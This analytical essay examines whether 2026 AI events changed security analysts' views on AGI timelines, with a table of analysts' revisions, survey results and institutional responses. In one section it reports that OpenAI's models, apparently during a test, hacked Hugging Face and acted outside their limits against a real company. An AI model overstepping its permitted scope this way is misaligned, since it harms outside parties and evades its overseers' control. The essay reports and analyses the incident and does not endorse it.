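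Mythos mattered to Sebastian Mallaby's view of how dangerous AI models are, but not to his view of whether one lab can win for good. In a June 2026 interview, published by the Council on Foreign Relations as *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”*, Mallaby, who works at the Council, stood by the phrase "singularity delusion" for the idea that the first lab to automate its own research wins permanently. He thought liability, internal politics and shortages of computing power would slow adoption however clever the model. But he also said Mythos could destabilize the whole internet if it got loose. He put China about eight months behind and expected a Chinese company to release an equivalent that any criminal could download. In his view, even a 15-month gap would not remove that danger, and he wanted a federal agency with the power to block unsafe models before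 release, as regulators do with drugs.

An analyst can therefore be skeptical about racing and alarmed about proliferation without contradiction. Readers who sort analysts into two camps would wrongly conclude from Mallaby's alarm that he had switched sides.

Mythos did less to change people's views on China policy. The NonZero Newsletter complained that calls for cooperation with Beijing after Mythos came mainly from older commentators, while the rising generation of the security establishment, including Buchanan, seemed uninterested in discussing it. The complaint comes from an advocate of cooperation and rests on a few examples, but it fits the pattern in which people interpret an event as support for a policy they already favor.

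### The July incident and the results of autumn 2026

When OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, both camps could interpret the event using views they already held. Concerned analysts saw an AI acting outside its limits against a real company. To skeptics such as Lindsay, who see overconfidence in automation as a normal problem of organizations, it looked like an example of that problem. Their interpretation would have been stronger if skeptics had predicted that a test could spill into outside systems. The concerned interpretation would be stronger if the models had been pursuing an aim of their own.

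Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that the safety community had known of such capabilities in theory and that seeing them in practice prompted a response. More than 1,000 researchers and engineers at frontier companies signed a letter warning that development could outrun human understanding and control. A House subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. In September the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* credited a series of incidents and stark warnings from researchers with moving the risk of self-improving AI into the center of public debate. Connor Martin, the Council's expert, thought the companies' competing incentives could still prevent a slowdown. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026)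 asked its own experts to assess the danger to the human race, which defense think tanks rarely asked their staff to do three years earlier.

These responses show that the incident changed the agenda. They are weaker evidence that it changed individual beliefs, because the people who signed letters and wrote warnings may have held the same views in June.

The autumn's mathematical and cryptographic results are so recent that there is little record yet of whether they changed analysts' minds. Croxton reported in Defense One that experts thought superintelligent AI might come as soon as 2027, under a headline quoting an admission of having been "seriously wrong." The reason given was that AI had begun to speed up research. Defense One published the article on November 19, the day before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came out and more than two weeks before Anthropic and OpenAI announced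 their discoveries in cryptography on December 5, so it was not a response to either.

The proof should come as little surprise to skeptics who had already conceded that AI excels where a computer can check the answer. Skeptics who had cited shallow reasoning as a reason to doubt AGI, as Horowitz and Kahn did in 2025, have more to explain.

### Who has revised in print

| Analyst | Earlier position | Later texts | Revision |
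|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz | September 2025: superintelligence is not imminent, so adoption should come first | January 2026: superintelligence unlikely, and "adoption" should be the word of the year | None on AGI |
| Kahn | The same article | February 2026, with Horowitz, on military adoption and global cooperation | None on AGI |
| Lindsay | November 2025: chance of AGI "approximately zero" | No later text on the question | None |
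| Kahl | July 2025: several races, not one | 2026: the single AI race is a myth | None; he developed the argument |
| Schmidt | Early 2025: AGI likely by 2030 | August 2025: timing uncertain, and fixation on AGI harmful | Yes, toward the skeptics |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | April 2025: AI is a normal technology | Late 2025 and 2026: strong AGI would not be normal; agents need separate tests of reliability | Refined, not withdrawn |
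| Mitre | February 2025: plan for AGI under uncertainty | July 2025, with Kahl: a sprint to AGI is too narrow a view | None on the need to plan |
| Predd | 2025: plan for the worst | 2026: look for goals that all sides share | Change of emphasis |
| Buchanan | March 2025: very capable AI within a few years | 2026: frontier success is not enough without adoption | Change of emphasis |
| Authors of *AI 2027* | April 2025: a scenario with superintelligence by late 2027 | Later dates by the end of 2025, then earlier ones in 2026 | Yes, twice |

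The most important gap is the silence after Anthropic announced Mythos. In January, three months before the announcement, Horowitz wrote in McGuire and colleagues that it was wrong to describe AI as either an imminent breakthrough or a bursting bubble. In the same collection, McGuire predicted that the debate between hype and skepticism would end in 2026, and it has not. The titles listed for Horowitz and Kahn by the Council on Foreign Relations suggest that they kept their attention on adoption. An author who publishes nothing new on AGI may still have changed their mind, so a planner who relies on the 2025 article should ask its authors whether they stand by its timing.

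Narayanan and Kapoor have been more specific than most about what would prove them wrong, naming recursive self-improvement as the danger to their thesis. Their later work addresses a different weakness of current systems, their unreliability. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), a paper they co-wrote proposes that developers measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged. If those measurements showed reliability catching up, one of their reasons for expecting slow adoption would weaken.

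The *AI 2027* forecasters changed their dates most often, partly because they had given dates. Even in April 2025, some of them expected AGI later than their scenario year, and in their exchange with Narayanan and Kapoor, three of them gave median dates in the 2030s. When progress accelerated in 2026, they brought their dates forward again. Critics can fairly say that a forecast that moves back and then forward within about a year is not very precise, but it changed in response to evidence, as a forecast should. The events on the list could hardly have changed Mitre's position, because he asks governments to prepare whatever the date.

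### What practitioners said about their own timelines

In the IST survey, several respondents volunteered that their own forecasts had shortened over recent months. They wrote that capability was arriving faster and that control felt less assured. Others said the security community lagged behind events, and one wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still."

Mauro quotes Tkeshelashvili as saying that the survey opened right after Mythos and closed just before the Hugging Face incident, so the incident cannot explain the shorter timelines. Mythos might explain them, and so might the steady improvement of the AI tools that most respondents used at least several times a week.

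These remarks are limited evidence. The survey team reported that "several" people made them but gave no count, and people who lengthened their timelines may have felt less need to say so. Someone who now expects AGI in 2030 may also misremember what they expected a year ago. The comments are still better evidence of changed minds than the survey's median of 2032, because a single median cannot show change over time.

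### What institutions did

RAND's AGI initiative has grown into a program that appears permanent. Its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* reports hundreds of "Day After" simulations with policymakers, industry leaders, academics and foreign partners. By November 2026 the center's page listed 75 publications and commentaries. A recent one argues that AGI will not give strategists the time to adapt that they had with nuclear weapons. Another considers a skeptic's question, how resilient American innovation would be if future breakthroughs came from something other than ever-larger language models.

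Other institutions studied AGI without adopting the concerned camp's conclusions. CNAS (2026) advertised its report on AGI as keeping "appropriate skepticism" toward the technology's most ardent boosters. In July the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* asked foreign policy experts to predict the effects of frontier AI by 2035. The February Marine Corps University essay on strong AI opens with a fictional announcement by OpenAI in late 2026 that it has achieved preliminary AGI. Planners write scenarios about things they consider possible, so these projects show that AGI has become a respectable planning subject, but not how likely the writers think it is.

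Cooperation between rivals is a better sign that analysts have changed their minds than the number of publications is. Mitre, Predd and Horowitz were joint editors of the volume by Kreps and colleagues in September 2025, before Mythos and during the disappointment over GPT-5, so the events of 2026 cannot have brought them together.

### Funding, elections and invitations

Funding could also explain some apparent shifts in opinion. RAND's center depends partly on philanthropic gifts, though RAND says that donors have no influence over findings. Even if that is true, donors who worry about AGI can increase the number of people paid to study it, so opinion can appear to shift through hiring even if nobody has changed their mind. Funding explains the center's growth better than it explains Schmidt's change of position, which went against the interests of anyone selling a race to AGI.

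Elections can have the same effect. If ten officials leave and ten others replace them, and seven of the first group but only three of the second expect AGI soon, the share falls from 70 to 30 percent even though nobody changed their mind. Something like this happened in January 2025. Biden's team had built its strategy on getting to AGI first, whereas Sacks defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong."

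The administration's turn in April 2026 is more informative because the president was the same. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins 2026) describes officials who showed interest in clamping down on AI risks after companies with early access to Mythos warned that it could undermine critical infrastructure. By early June, people aligned with Silicon Valley had pushed back, and the policy was wavering. Mallaby calls the result chaotic. He says the government took control of the model's release, allowed a wider release, and then told Anthropic to withdraw the model, while leaving a comparable OpenAI model alone. Mythos clearly got officials' attention, but they later followed the people lobbying them at least as closely as they followed the evidence.

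Event invitations also affect which analysts the public hears. Mitre gave the keynote when IST launched its survey. Mauro's highlights quote the survey's authors, IST's chief executive, a biosecurity specialist and a representative of the Future of Life Institute, which paid for the project. None of them speaks for the minority of respondents who rejected AGI as a planning concept, so a listener could leave such an event thinking the debate was over.

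IST could ask the same 111 people the same questions again to learn whether individuals changed their minds or whether hiring, elections and guest lists changed the mix of people. They first answered before the July incident, the autumn's discoveries and METR's estimate of faster research, so IST could compare each person's answers from before and after those events. At the original $150 each, paying them would cost $16,650.
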